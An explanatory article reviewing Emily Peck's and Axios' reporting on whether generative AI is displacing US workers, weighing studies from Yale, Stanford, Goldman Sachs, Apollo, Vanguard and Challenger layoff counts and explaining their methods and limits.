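# Emily Peck's reporting on whether AI is displacing workers

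## Emily Peck's coverage and the question it addresses

Emily Peck is a national correspondent at Axios, a US news company that specialises in very short articles. According to her Axios author page, *Emily Peck*, she covers the economy and how public policy affects the way Americans live and work. One question on that beat is whether generative AI (software such as ChatGPT and Claude, which writes text and computer code on request) is putting people out of work. Economists have studied employment data for an answer since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they disagree about their findings. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), presents a common middle position that the effect on overall employment is probably small, though AI may explain part of the trouble new graduates have in finding work.

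Peck has been at Axios since 2022. She previously spent nearly a decade at HuffPost as an editor and reporter, and before that was an editor at The Wall Street Journal, according to Roush (2026), in *Peck returns to Axios Markets newsletter*. She also co-hosts the podcast Slate Money. In February 2026 she took over Axios Markets, a newsletter she had previously co-written, from Madison Mills, who moved to covering AI. So Peck covers the subject as an economics reporter, working mostly from other people's studies.

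### The forecast that set the terms

On 28 May 2025, Peck's colleagues Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen published an interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column. Amodei said that within one to five years (May 2026 to May 2030), AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Axios (2026) put US unemployment at 4.4% in January 2026, so even the low end of Amodei's range would be more than double that rate. He repeated the warning about jobs at an Axios conference in Washington in September 2025, as VandeHei recounted in Axios' *Jobs crisis in plain sight* (2025).

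VandeHei and Allen also described how the losses would come about. In their account, AI companies keep improving their models, the government neither regulates them nor warns the public, and most workers pay little attention. Then employers notice the savings, more or less all at once. They stop opening new positions, stop filling the ones people leave, and then replace their remaining workers. If that order is right, a drop in hiring should show up in the data well before a wave of layoffs does. Citing Anthropic's research, they noted that people were then using AI mainly for help with their work. Amodei expected use to shift towards AI doing the work itself, perhaps within two years.

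The column offered thin evidence that this had already begun. It relied largely on private conversations with chief executives and on layoffs at Microsoft, Walmart and CrowdStrike, and it included a statement mentioning AI only from CrowdStrike. Critics told Amodei he was hyping his own product. He does have an interest in making the technology sound powerful, but he also proposed a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from their models, which would cost Anthropic money. Axios has a small stake in the matter too. VandeHei and Allen disclosed that its managers must explain why AI won't be doing a job before the company approves the position.

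On 7 September 2025 Axios reported in *AI job anxiety* that workers and job seekers were increasingly nervous about AI, at a time when jobs were scarce for other reasons. In July there were more unemployed people than open positions for the first time in four years, and the economy added only 22,000 jobs in August. Axios called AI's part in this "a big unknown". Its best example was Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who said he had cut his customer service agents from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed fewer people. About a month earlier, Benioff had told Axios that Salesforce would add thousands of sales staff, so AI's effect on jobs there would look quite different depending on whether one counted only customer service or the whole payroll.

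### The articles

Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) is certainly by Peck, because Axios named her as the writer in that morning's Axios AM, its general newsletter. The article is part of a longer run of Axios articles on AI and jobs. Those without a reporter's name are credited here to the newsroom, not to Peck.

- 29 May 2025: Oxford Economics linked the rising unemployment of recent graduates partly to AI, as Axios reported in *AI is keeping recent college grads out of work* (2025).
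- 7 September 2025: Axios published its article on workers' anxiety.
- 3 October 2025: The Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption of the broader labor market, as Axios reported in *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025).
- 7 November 2025: Goldman Sachs said that AI was not why the job market was weak, Axios (2025) told readers of Axios Markets, three months before Peck's return to it.
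- 17 December 2025: Vanguard found faster growth of jobs and pay in the most exposed occupations, as Axios reported in *AI is creating more work, countering the doomers for now* (2025).
- 15 January 2026: Peck reported Anthropic's finding that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs.
- 2 April 2026: MIT researchers concluded that AI would change how people work without replacing them en masse, according to an Axios story excerpted in MIT FutureTech's *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026).
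- 31 July 2026: The investment firm Apollo found slower wage growth in exposed occupations and no significant effect on employment, as Axios reported in *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026).
- 23 November 2026: Peck's colleagues Neil Irwin and Courtenay Brown reported that AI's effect may be showing up as slower hiring, in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026).

Most of these articles cover a single new study, so their headlines can conflict. The headline in May was that AI was keeping graduates out of work, in October that the crisis was bigger than AI, and in December that AI was creating jobs. The studies conflict less than the headlines do, because they covered different groups of workers and measured different things.

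Peck's January article covered the fourth edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, a recurring study of what people use Claude for. Anthropic's researchers had Claude sort an anonymized sample from 2 million conversations. Among other things, Claude judged whether the user had handed a task over entirely ("translate this into French") or was working on it with Claude ("let's write this report together"). Collaborative work made up 52% of work on the Claude site, down from 57% a year earlier. Peck also reported that 49% of jobs could now use AI in at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% in early 2025.

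She then distinguished roles such as data entry, where AI takes on large portions of the work and which look more open to automation, from jobs such as radiologist or therapist, where it removes routine work and leaves more time for clients. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, told her that Claude tends to struggle most on the most complex tasks people give it, which makes human oversight more valuable there. Peck warned that the technology was improving quickly and that Anthropic has an interest in portraying it as revolutionary. She concluded that the "job apocalypse" had not arrived yet.

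The 52% covers only conversations on the Claude site, which Anthropic (2026) treats as consumer use. Anthropic separates these from requests that reach Claude through its programming interface, which come mostly from businesses. The figure would therefore exclude a company that builds Claude into its own software so that no employee types anything, and one would expect more tasks to be handed over to Claude entirely in that kind of use.

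### What the Axios format leaves out

An Axios article opens with a sentence or two of news. Most of the rest is bullets of a sentence or two, under stock labels such as "Why it matters", "How it works", "By the numbers", "Reality check" and "The bottom line". The November 2025 edition of Axios Markets was billed as 1,000 words and a four-minute read. The format makes a finding easy to locate and remember, and the "Reality check" label gives caveats a regular place, but it leaves little room to explain how a study works or how uncertain its estimate is.

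In its July 2026 article on pay, for example, Axios reported that after 2023, wages adjusted for inflation grew 6.7 percentage points less in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. The figure comes from *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), which covered 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and used a method called difference-in-differences. Edlich and Slok took the change in pay in the exposed occupations from before the cut-off date to after it, subtracted the change in the other occupations over the same period, and attributed the remainder to AI. This method assumes that pay in both groups would have moved in parallel without AI.

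Axios said which groups the economists compared but left out the method's name, its assumption and any margin of error. It did include a good objection to the assumption. The rush to build data centers has raised pay for electricians and construction workers, who belong to the less exposed group, so part of the gap could come from their gains.

Even the unit is unclear. Edlich and Slok wrote of a "6.7% decline in real wage growth", while Axios gave the figure in percentage points, and neither phrase makes clear whether the gap opened once or widens every year. The study put the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7% of a salary of roughly $72,000. So the estimate most likely means that pay ended up about 6.7% lower than it would otherwise have been.

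Small errors also matter more in short bullets. Peck's January article originally dated the 36% figure to three months earlier, and Axios later corrected that to early 2025. The 13-point rise had taken about a year, so the mistake made AI appear to be spreading several times faster than it was. The Axios AM summary from the same morning still has the uncorrected version.

### Exposure, substitution and augmentation

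Exposure is the degree to which AI could do, or speed up, the tasks in an occupation. It does not mean the jobs will disappear. To measure it, researchers usually start from O*NET, a US Labor Department database that lists the tasks of nearly every occupation. They then have experts or an AI model judge which tasks AI could handle. Newer measures count the tasks for which people already use AI. Slok (2026), in *AI Exposure*, listed five measures in current use and concluded that there was no consensus on what "exposure" means.

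The choice of measure changes the answer a great deal. Peck's 49% of jobs and the Apollo study's exposed group both come from Anthropic's data. Edlich and Slok, however, counted an occupation as highly exposed only if it scored at least 0.5 on Anthropic's index. Eleven occupations passed, with about 3.7% of the labor force in them. (One figure counts occupations and the other counts workers, but few readers of a headline about "exposed jobs" would guess that the difference could be so large.)

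AI can affect an exposed job through substitution or augmentation. In substitution, which Anthropic and Peck call automation, AI does a task in place of a worker. In augmentation, AI helps a worker do the task better or faster, but the worker is still needed. Substitution does not necessarily reduce employment, nor is augmentation necessarily harmless, because both terms describe tasks and whether a job survives also depends on other factors.

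If AI makes each of ten people who prepare reports 25% faster, eight can do the work of ten. If customers want the same number of reports as before, two jobs are at risk, even though AI only assists the workers. If cheaper reports lead customers to order 25% more, all ten keep their jobs, and if demand grows by more than that, the office has to hire. Goldman Sachs economists describe this mechanism in *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) and estimate that such gains partly offset the jobs lost to substitution. In the May 2025 article on graduates, however, Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics told Axios that junior jobs were probably disappearing because the people above them had become more productive.

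Displacement means the loss of work to AI, including both jobs that end and hires that would have been made if AI had not done the work. When those hires are never made, there is no dismissed worker to interview and no layoff announcement to count.

### Why the usual statistics can disagree

The unemployment rate is the percentage of the labor force that is out of work and looking for a job. The labor force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. If 96 people in a labor force of 100 have jobs and 4 are looking, the rate is 4%. If one of the four stops looking and goes back to college, the labor force shrinks to 99 and the rate drops to about 3%, even though nobody has found a job.

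Employment rises when hires outnumber departures, which include people who quit or retire. A company with 1,000 staff that loses 100 a year this way can shrink by a tenth in a year without dismissing anyone if it doesn't replace them. Existing employees would notice very little, but people hoping to join, who are disproportionately young, would find fewer openings. National unemployment might barely move, particularly if the labor force is also growing slowly. Restrictive immigration policy can slow that growth, and Axios mentioned it among the forces acting on the job market in 2025. Irwin and Brown were considering this possibility when they wrote of slower hiring instead of rising unemployment.

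Researchers who suspect such an effect often compare occupations that are more exposed to AI with those that are less exposed. If employment grows by 2% in the exposed occupations and by 10% in the others, the exposed group has fallen behind by 8 percentage points. This is a relative employment decline, but the exposed occupations still added jobs, so a headline like "AI cut jobs by 8%" would be wrong.

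Apollo found slower wage growth but no detectable loss of jobs, which could happen if workers who fear replacement stop asking for raises. Axios offered that explanation and quoted a JPMorgan investment strategist who agreed, but the study did not test it.

### Three questions that run together

Much of the public argument about AI and jobs mixes up what AI could do, what it has done to jobs so far, and what it will do. The Axios AM edition of 15 January 2026 covered all three. It cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate tasks accounting for 25% of US work hours, and Elon Musk's much bolder view that AI could already replace half of white-collar jobs. VandeHei and Allen conceded that there was little evidence so far of AI destroying white-collar jobs in large numbers, but they still expected massive disruption.

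These views are compatible. A company may have software that can do a task and still not use it, because of cost, errors, law or habit, and a labor market that looks calm this year may not stay calm. Exposure scores estimate what AI can do, and employment statistics show what has happened so far, so neither is a forecast. A forecast also requires assumptions about how fast the technology improves and how fast employers adopt it, and small changes in those assumptions can greatly change the result. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reported three scenarios from Anthropic for 2030. Compared with $33.6 trillion without AI, the economy reaches $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, a gain of under 2%, and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one, a gain of about a third.

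Axios has sometimes drawn this distinction itself, as when its December 2025 article on Vanguard's findings described the evidence as a snapshot and not a forecast. Peck's January article was less careful. She set Amodei's prediction beside his own company's study and wrote that the study painted "a more nuanced picture", as though it were evidence against the prediction. But the study described how people had used Claude in 2025, and Amodei's prediction covered the years up to 2030. VandeHei and Allen's original column had also noted, from earlier Anthropic research, that people were using AI mainly for help with their work, and the new study found the same. The collaborative share fell only slightly, from 57% to 52%, and the data come from one company's website, but the change is in the direction Amodei predicted.

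## The case that AI has not disrupted the job market as a whole

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the kinds of jobs people hold should be changing unusually fast. Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee looked for such a change in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, published in October 2025 by the Budget Lab at Yale, a nonpartisan policy research center. They found that the job market was broadly stable.

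### The Yale study

Friedman noted in the newsletter *AI and jobs* that the researchers used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey from which the government calculates the unemployment rate. They tracked how much the occupational mix, meaning the share of all workers in each occupation, changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, or until about August 2025.

Their measure is a dissimilarity index, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each occupation's share of workers: D = ½ Σ |sᵢ(t) − sᵢ(0)|, where sᵢ(0) is occupation i's share at the start and sᵢ(t) is its share t months later. For example, if three occupations go from 50%, 30% and 20% of workers to 46%, 31% and 23%, the changes of 4, 1 and 3 points add up to 8, and half of that is 4, so the mix has changed by 4%. The formula halves the sum because every shift appears in it twice, as a loss for one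 occupation and a gain for another. The result is the smallest percentage of workers who would have to switch occupations to turn the old mix into the new one.

A figure like 4% means little by itself, because the mix is always changing. The researchers therefore looked at similar periods after the introduction of the PC and the internet. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* reported that the mix had changed slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than in those earlier periods. But the mix had begun changing faster before ChatGPT came out, so AI may not be the main cause.

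A boom in nursing would raise the index just as a collapse in copywriting would, so the researchers also sorted occupations by their exposure to AI. The percentages of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure stayed very steady. The researchers then looked at the unemployed. If AI were pushing people out of exposed jobs, a growing share of the unemployed should have come from those jobs, but the researchers found no such pattern.

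These checks are much better at detecting large effects than small ones. If an occupation with 1% of all workers loses a fifth of its share, its workers could reasonably call that a collapse, but the index rises by only 0.2%. The researchers wrote that their method might miss a small fire on the stove but would certainly notice the house burning down, and that their results were consistent with evidence of AI hurting early-career workers.

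Friedman objects that such tools can't measure how AI changes the work within a job. He is right, because an accountant who hands half her tasks to software is still an accountant in the survey. But his objection counts against the claim that AI has changed little at work, not the claim that few people have lost their jobs because of AI.

On 3 October 2025 Axios correctly reported the main result, that the occupational mix looked similar to the PC and early internet eras. It left out that the mix had changed slightly faster this time and why the researchers discounted that. Axios also attributed weak hiring more to economic conditions and government actions than to automation. This explanation is a bigger problem because the only figures Axios gave were counts of layoffs, and the reasons companies give for layoffs don't explain why other companies aren't hiring. Federal Reserve chair Jerome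 Powell, whom Axios also quoted, held a similar view about AI's role and called that view "a bit of a guess".

### Newer data from 2026

The Budget Lab has kept updating its analysis, and by early 2026 the mix of jobs had still not changed fast enough to suggest a major shift, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*. The Lab also found that people from highly exposed jobs were not staying unemployed for longer, as they probably would if AI had made their skills less valuable. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) summarises the Budget Lab's 2026 finding as little relationship between AI exposure and changes in aggregate employment.

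Researchers at SIEPR reached a similar conclusion from unemployment rates. They divided workers into five groups by exposure to AI and found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and 0.85 points in the least exposed. If AI were the main reason for rising unemployment, one would expect a larger rise in the most exposed group. They also cited Census Bureau data in which only 5% of firms reported that AI had affected their employment, with as many reporting gains as losses.

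The national unemployment rate was still low in October 2026, at 4.1% (Blake, 2026, *List of companies laying off employees in December*). But payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and the government lowered its payroll figures for September and October by a combined 78,000 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). One bad month proves little about AI, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the low unemployment rate.

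### Faster growth in exposed occupations

Some economists go further and argue that AI is good for employment. On 17 December 2025 Axios reported on an analysis by Vanguard, a large fund manager. Vanguard used a Labor Department database to separate occupations whose tasks AI could assist with or take over, such as data analysis, from occupations with little exposure, such as construction and cleaning. Between the second quarters of 2023 and 2025, inflation-adjusted pay rose 3.8% in the most exposed occupations and 0.7% in all the others, while employment rose 1.7% and 0.8% respectively.

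These numbers are hard to reconcile with mass displacement in exposed occupations as a group. They are much weaker evidence for Axios' headline, which credited AI with creating more work. Data analysts and cleaners differ in more than their exposure to AI, so demand for the two can diverge for other reasons. If the exposed occupations were already growing faster before ChatGPT, AI may have added nothing to their growth, or even slowed it. Axios gave no figures for earlier years that would help settle this. Much of the research on AI and labor demand relies on the same kind of comparison, and Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes that research as inconclusive.

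The pay figure has a further weakness, because average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. In an office with four senior analysts on $100,000 and two juniors on $60,000, the average is about $86,700. If a fifth senior replaces one of the juniors, the average rises by almost 8%, to about $93,300. So if companies were turning away from junior staff, as pessimists fear, the change could look like good news about pay in a comparison like Vanguard's. Axios did not report whether Vanguard had corrected for this.

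The Apollo study, by Edlich and Slok, used a much narrower definition of high exposure and found the opposite for pay. Real wage growth fell by 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter, while top earners saw no significant effect. Both studies are consistent with little or no loss of jobs overall, but the effect on pay changes direction with the method, so neither pay result should be the basis for a headline on its own.

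Axios included the necessary caution further down in the article, quoting Gimbel on how much else was changing in the labor market and adding that AI's effect had been difficult to isolate. The headline made a much stronger claim than the article supports.

### How much unemployment AI has added

In April 2026 two banks estimated AI's effect on unemployment so far, as reported in Axios' *AI's impact on the job market is starting to show up*. Goldman Sachs scored occupations by exposure to AI and separated those in which AI can fully substitute for workers, such as proofreader, from those in which it augments their work, such as doctor. Its economists estimated that over the previous year substitution had raised the unemployment rate by 0.16 percentage points and augmentation had lowered it by 0.06 points, for a net increase of 0.1 point. Morgan Stanley did a similar analysis and concluded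 that AI had added at most 0.1 point.

The US labor force has roughly 170 million people, so Goldman's estimates amount to about 270,000 more unemployed people through substitution and 100,000 fewer through augmentation. The net increase of 170,000 is small for the economy as a whole, but it doesn't show that the people who gained work are mostly not the people who lost it.

An effect of this size would also be impossible to detect in the official unemployment rate, which is reported to only one decimal place and moves by 0.1 point for many reasons. The banks' estimates therefore depend heavily on how they sorted the occupations, and Axios gave no margin of error for either estimate. The sorting is difficult even for experts. About ten years ago Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five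 years. Morgan Stanley's analysts pointed out that the number of radiologists and their pay have both risen since.

Goldman's economists later estimated that, as of June 2026, AI was reducing employment by about 11,000 jobs a month, net, in the industries it affected, Lichtenberg reported. In December they named marketing, graphic design, customer service and some tech jobs as the areas under pressure. They also found that parts of the economy with higher AI adoption had weaker job growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment, a statistically significant relationship.

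The same economists estimated that construction employment tied to data centers had run 319,000 jobs above trend since 2022. Until the buildings are finished, this work can keep total employment steady even if AI is removing office jobs, though few displaced graphic designers will move into electrical contracting.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

The layoff figures in Axios' October 2025 article came from the *Challenger Report September 2025* (2025) by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. Each month, the firm counts the job cuts US employers announce and records the reasons they give. In the first nine months of 2025, employers attributed 17,375 cuts to AI and another 20,219 to "technological updates", which may include AI. They attributed 208,227 to economic conditions. The largest category, with 293,753 cuts among federal workers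 and contractors, was "DOGE actions", named after the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort.

Axios copied the numbers accurately but described them as jobs lost, when the firm counts announced plans. The comparison with DOGE mainly shows how unusual the year was for the federal government, though excluding all DOGE-related cuts raises AI's share only from 1.8% to 2.8%. Axios also left out the trend, as employers had announced 7,000 of the 17,375 AI cuts in September alone, when AI accounted for 13% of all announced cuts.

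The count has grown a great deal since then. The 2026 totals below come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. The AI figures for November and the year to date come from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the firm's data. The AI figures for May and October come from Lichtenberg.

| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
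|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 2025 | 17,375 | 946,426 | 1.8% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

Job cuts attributed to AI were up 160% from the same eleven months of 2025, while announced cuts overall fell by 41%. It is no longer rare for employers to blame AI, but they still blame the economy more often. In November they attributed a third of their cuts to market and economic conditions, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

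The monthly figures swing too much to be a good measure of AI's effect on jobs. They fell by a factor of about thirty between May and October, and AI's ability to replace people can't have fallen that much. A few large announcements can probably determine whether a month's figure is high or low, and the announced cuts may be years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

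Employers also have a motive to attribute job cuts to AI. Morgan Stanley's analysts warned that investors were rewarding stories about cutting costs, which gives companies "a strong incentive" to present ordinary efficiency programs as AI-driven, a practice critics call AI-washing. Rogelberg reported that Oxford Economics suspected some firms of presenting the consequences of earlier over-hiring as good news. Gimbel told her that no chief executive wants to tell shareholders he mismanaged the last few years, and that talking about a fast-changing world sounds much better. These motives make companies' stated reasons weak evidence, though they don't show that any particular company is lying.

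Some companies may cut jobs to pay for AI rather than because AI can do the work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing the jobs, the money for them was going to AI. If a company dismisses 500 people to pay for computing power, they have lost their jobs, but AI has not displaced them in the sense of taking over their work.

The count can also be too low, since it leaves out jobs that companies don't fill. Not every company investing heavily in AI blames it for layoffs, either. When Amazon announced 16,000 cuts in January 2026, it said it was reducing bureaucracy. Because the count can be wrong in either direction, the higher count in 2026 doesn't prove that AI is harmful, just as the low count in 2025 wasn't good evidence that it was harmless.

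### Groups that national figures can miss

The small disruption that the Yale researchers compared to a fire could be affecting graduates of particular majors. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that new graduates from the majors most exposed to AI had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they shifted into lower-paying sectors. These graduates are a small fraction of the labor force, so even losses this large would barely affect national figures.

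Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates as a whole in the summer of 2026, compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. They still found no significant rise when they included people who said they wanted a job but whom the official definition of unemployment excludes, although this broader measure put the graduates' unemployment rate nearly two points higher.

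Both results can be right. Fairlie and Wu's average includes graduates in nursing and teaching as well as computer science, and it counts a programmer who settles for a job in a shop as employed. The Yale index similarly misses differences by age. A Stanford study of payroll records found that employment fell among young workers in some exposed occupations but held up among their older colleagues, and an occupation can keep its share of all workers while that happens.

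### The missing white-collar jobs

Jobs that companies never fill are even harder to see. On 23 November 2026 Irwin and Brown reported an estimate that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The Burning Glass Institute produced the estimate with RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, helped to found. The researchers wrote that companies were failing to hire these workers in the first place, rather than laying them off.

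The 1.5 million shortfall is the difference between about 31.9 million actual jobs and the about 33.4 million projected by a trend line. Nobody held most of the missing jobs, so the estimate depends on the trend line's accuracy. If the line is 1% too high, the shortfall drops below 1.2 million. A firmer figure is the drop in white-collar employment of about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

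Irwin and Brown wrote that AI "may be to blame", and relayed the researchers' warning that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The timing supports those other causes, at least for the early part of the decline. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and SIEPR's researchers cite two papers in which hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after that but before ChatGPT's release. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) also points to a slowdown in summer jobs for teenagers, which has little to do with AI.

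But a general slowdown can't fully explain why white-collar employment shrank, because the rest of the economy kept adding jobs. The cause specific to office work could be AI, but it could also be interest rates and over-hiring, if companies with many office workers had expanded most when borrowing was cheap.

The report's best evidence that AI is displacing workers comes from job postings. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while in the economy as a whole it barely changed. AI taking over junior tasks could explain this, but so could those industries having hired too many juniors in 2021 and 2022, which are included in the average.

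A shortfall this large could be consistent with the Yale study. The US had roughly 155 million payroll jobs in April 2023, so losing 700,000 white-collar jobs and gaining 4.4 million others lowered the white-collar share from about 21% to about 20%. For just those two groups, the dissimilarity index is only about 1%.

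## The case that AI is already costing young workers jobs

On 29 May 2025 Axios reported on an Oxford Economics analysis of unemployment among recent graduates (people aged 22 to 27 with a bachelor's degree). Their three-month average unemployment rate was close to 6% in April, compared with just above 4% for the whole workforce.

Axios headlined the article "AI is keeping recent college grads out of work", but wrote in the first sentence only that AI "may be playing a role". The figures support nothing stronger, because they show that graduates were struggling but not why. The journalist Derek Thompson had made a hedged version of the same argument, and in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* he later listed the Axios headline among the stronger versions that followed his.

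Axios also compared the unemployment rates of young workers with and without degrees. The gap was about 1.6 percentage points, down from more than 8 points both after the 2008 financial crisis and in 2020. This comparison exaggerates the decline in the advantage of a degree, because both earlier gaps came from slumps that hit construction workers or restaurant staff especially hard. An ordinary year would have been a fairer comparison.

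Unemployment rates are a poor way to measure whether AI is costing young workers jobs. A graduate who has never had a job has no previous occupation, so nobody can say whether AI took over the work she would have done. The government's household survey also reaches only about 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages each month, so it includes very few young software developers.

### The Stanford payroll study

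In *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen avoided both problems by using payroll records from ADP, whose clients employ more than 25 million people in the US. They kept only companies with records for every month from January 2021 to September 2025, so that a company joining or leaving ADP would not look like a change in employment. They also left out part-time workers and the roughly 30% of workers without a recorded job title. The remaining sample had 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, including at least 250,000 aged 22 to 25.

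The researchers divided the workers by age and sorted their occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. They measured exposure using existing ratings of O*NET tasks, which an AI model had produced and people had checked. Software developers and customer service agents ranked high, and nursing aides ranked low.

From late 2022 to September 2025, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by 6% for 22- to 25-year-olds but grew by more than 8% for people aged 35 to 49. In the three less exposed groups, employment grew by 5% to 13% at every age. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 dropped nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022.

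Young people in exposed occupations might simply have worked for companies that were doing badly. To test this, the researchers compared workers within the same company, using a model that in simplified form is

log E[y] = α(company, exposure group) + β(company, month) + γ(exposure group, month)

Here y is the number of workers of a given age in one exposure group at one company in one month. The α term accounts for how many such workers the company normally has, and β accounts for anything that affects its whole workforce that month. γ measures how employment in an exposure group has changed relative to the least exposed group since October 2022. If a bank cuts its young tellers and its young cleaners by 10% each, β accounts for the cut and γ stays at zero, but if it cuts only the tellers, γ is negative.

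The researchers reported a 16% relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The estimates for older workers were much smaller and not statistically significant.

A relative decline can include jobs that were never added as well as jobs that were lost. Suppose exposed occupations go from 100 young workers to 94 while other occupations go from 100 to 110. The exposed occupations then have 16 fewer workers, or about 14.5% fewer, than if they had kept pace. Only six of those 16 jobs were lost, and the other ten are jobs that employers would have added.

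(The 16% may also be slightly too high. The paper gives the estimate as a decline of 15 log points, which works out at a fall of about 14%. To get 16%, one has to measure the gap from the lower number, as if one said that 110 is 17% more than 94.)

Axios' *AI is already taking jobs away from entry-level workers* (26 August 2025) reported that employment of young workers in these jobs had "dropped by 16%". It is unclear whether Peck wrote the article. It omitted the word "relative", so readers would conclude that about one in six of these jobs had disappeared, when the actual fall was about 6%. TIME also gave 16% but correctly called it a relative decline. The researchers have since said that the figure in that summer's version was 13%, so both outlets may have used an earlier draft.

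The rest of the Axios article was more careful. It said that older workers had not suffered a measurable loss, and it quoted Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who led the study, as saying "You can't know for sure". He suggested that AI, like a new graduate, has more book knowledge than experience. Senior workers know unwritten tricks of the trade that AI had not yet been able to learn.

### Substitution, augmentation and pay

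If AI is the cause, the losses should be larger where people use it to replace work than where they use it to help with work. The researchers checked this with Anthropic's data on Claude conversations. Employment of young workers fell in the occupations with the highest shares of use that replaced work, but grew about as fast as anywhere in those with the highest shares of use that helped with it.

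In the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tested substitution, augmentation and overall use of Claude together. An occupation one standard deviation higher on substitution had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25, 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30, and less than 1 point lower for those over 40. This is some of the best evidence in the study, because it's hard to see why interest rates, for example, would produce such a pattern.

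The evidence that augmentation creates jobs for young people is much weaker. In the same test, augmentation had no statistically significant effect on young workers, and only workers over 40 seemed to gain. Brynjolfsson told Axios that companies using AI to augment their staff were hiring more, but his study classified occupations by how people used Claude and had no information on what each employer was trying to do.

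The Stanford researchers found little difference by age or exposure in how base salaries changed, perhaps because employers are slow to adjust wages. Apollo's study, by Edlich and Slok, found the reverse, with slower pay growth in exposed occupations and no detectable effect on employment. The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because Apollo's covered workers of all ages and counted only a few occupations as highly exposed. Stanford's salary data also exclude bonuses, commissions, overtime and shares, so they could miss some changes in pay.

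A fall in junior hiring can by itself raise average pay, so in 2026 the Stanford researchers checked for this effect. Among people who stayed in the same job, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI, though not only for young workers. Starting pay for young new hires was not clearly related to exposure. Any differences in pay were small compared with the gap in employment.

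### The August 2026 update

Between ChatGPT's release and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with the other three groups.

By a simple comparison of growth rates, the gap widened by about 4 points in a year, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. The earlier figures of 13% and 16% came from the comparison within companies, so the 19% does not continue that series.

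The researchers stopped emphasizing the within-company estimate partly because the simple measure needs fewer assumptions. But after they improved their data processing, the within-company results also became more sensitive to choices such as which companies to include. Those results still point to a decline, though their precision varies. The added sensitivity weakens the study, since the within-company comparison had been one of its main defenses against other explanations.

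The update also made it clearer that the gap arose because employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations, rather than letting more of them go. The rate at which young workers left their jobs had fallen since 2022, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

Across all ages, employment in the sample grew by about 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large loss among them hardly changes the total.

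Brynjolfsson told The Washington Post that month that "there is still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). He expects unemployment in 2030 to be within its historical range, which would make Amodei's forecast wrong. The 2025 version of his study had already reported robust growth in overall employment, so this is less of a change of mind than Slashdot's headline suggests. He still warned about young workers, calling the effects on entry-level jobs "real, persistent and widening", and pointed out that companies that don't hire juniors now won't have experienced staff later.

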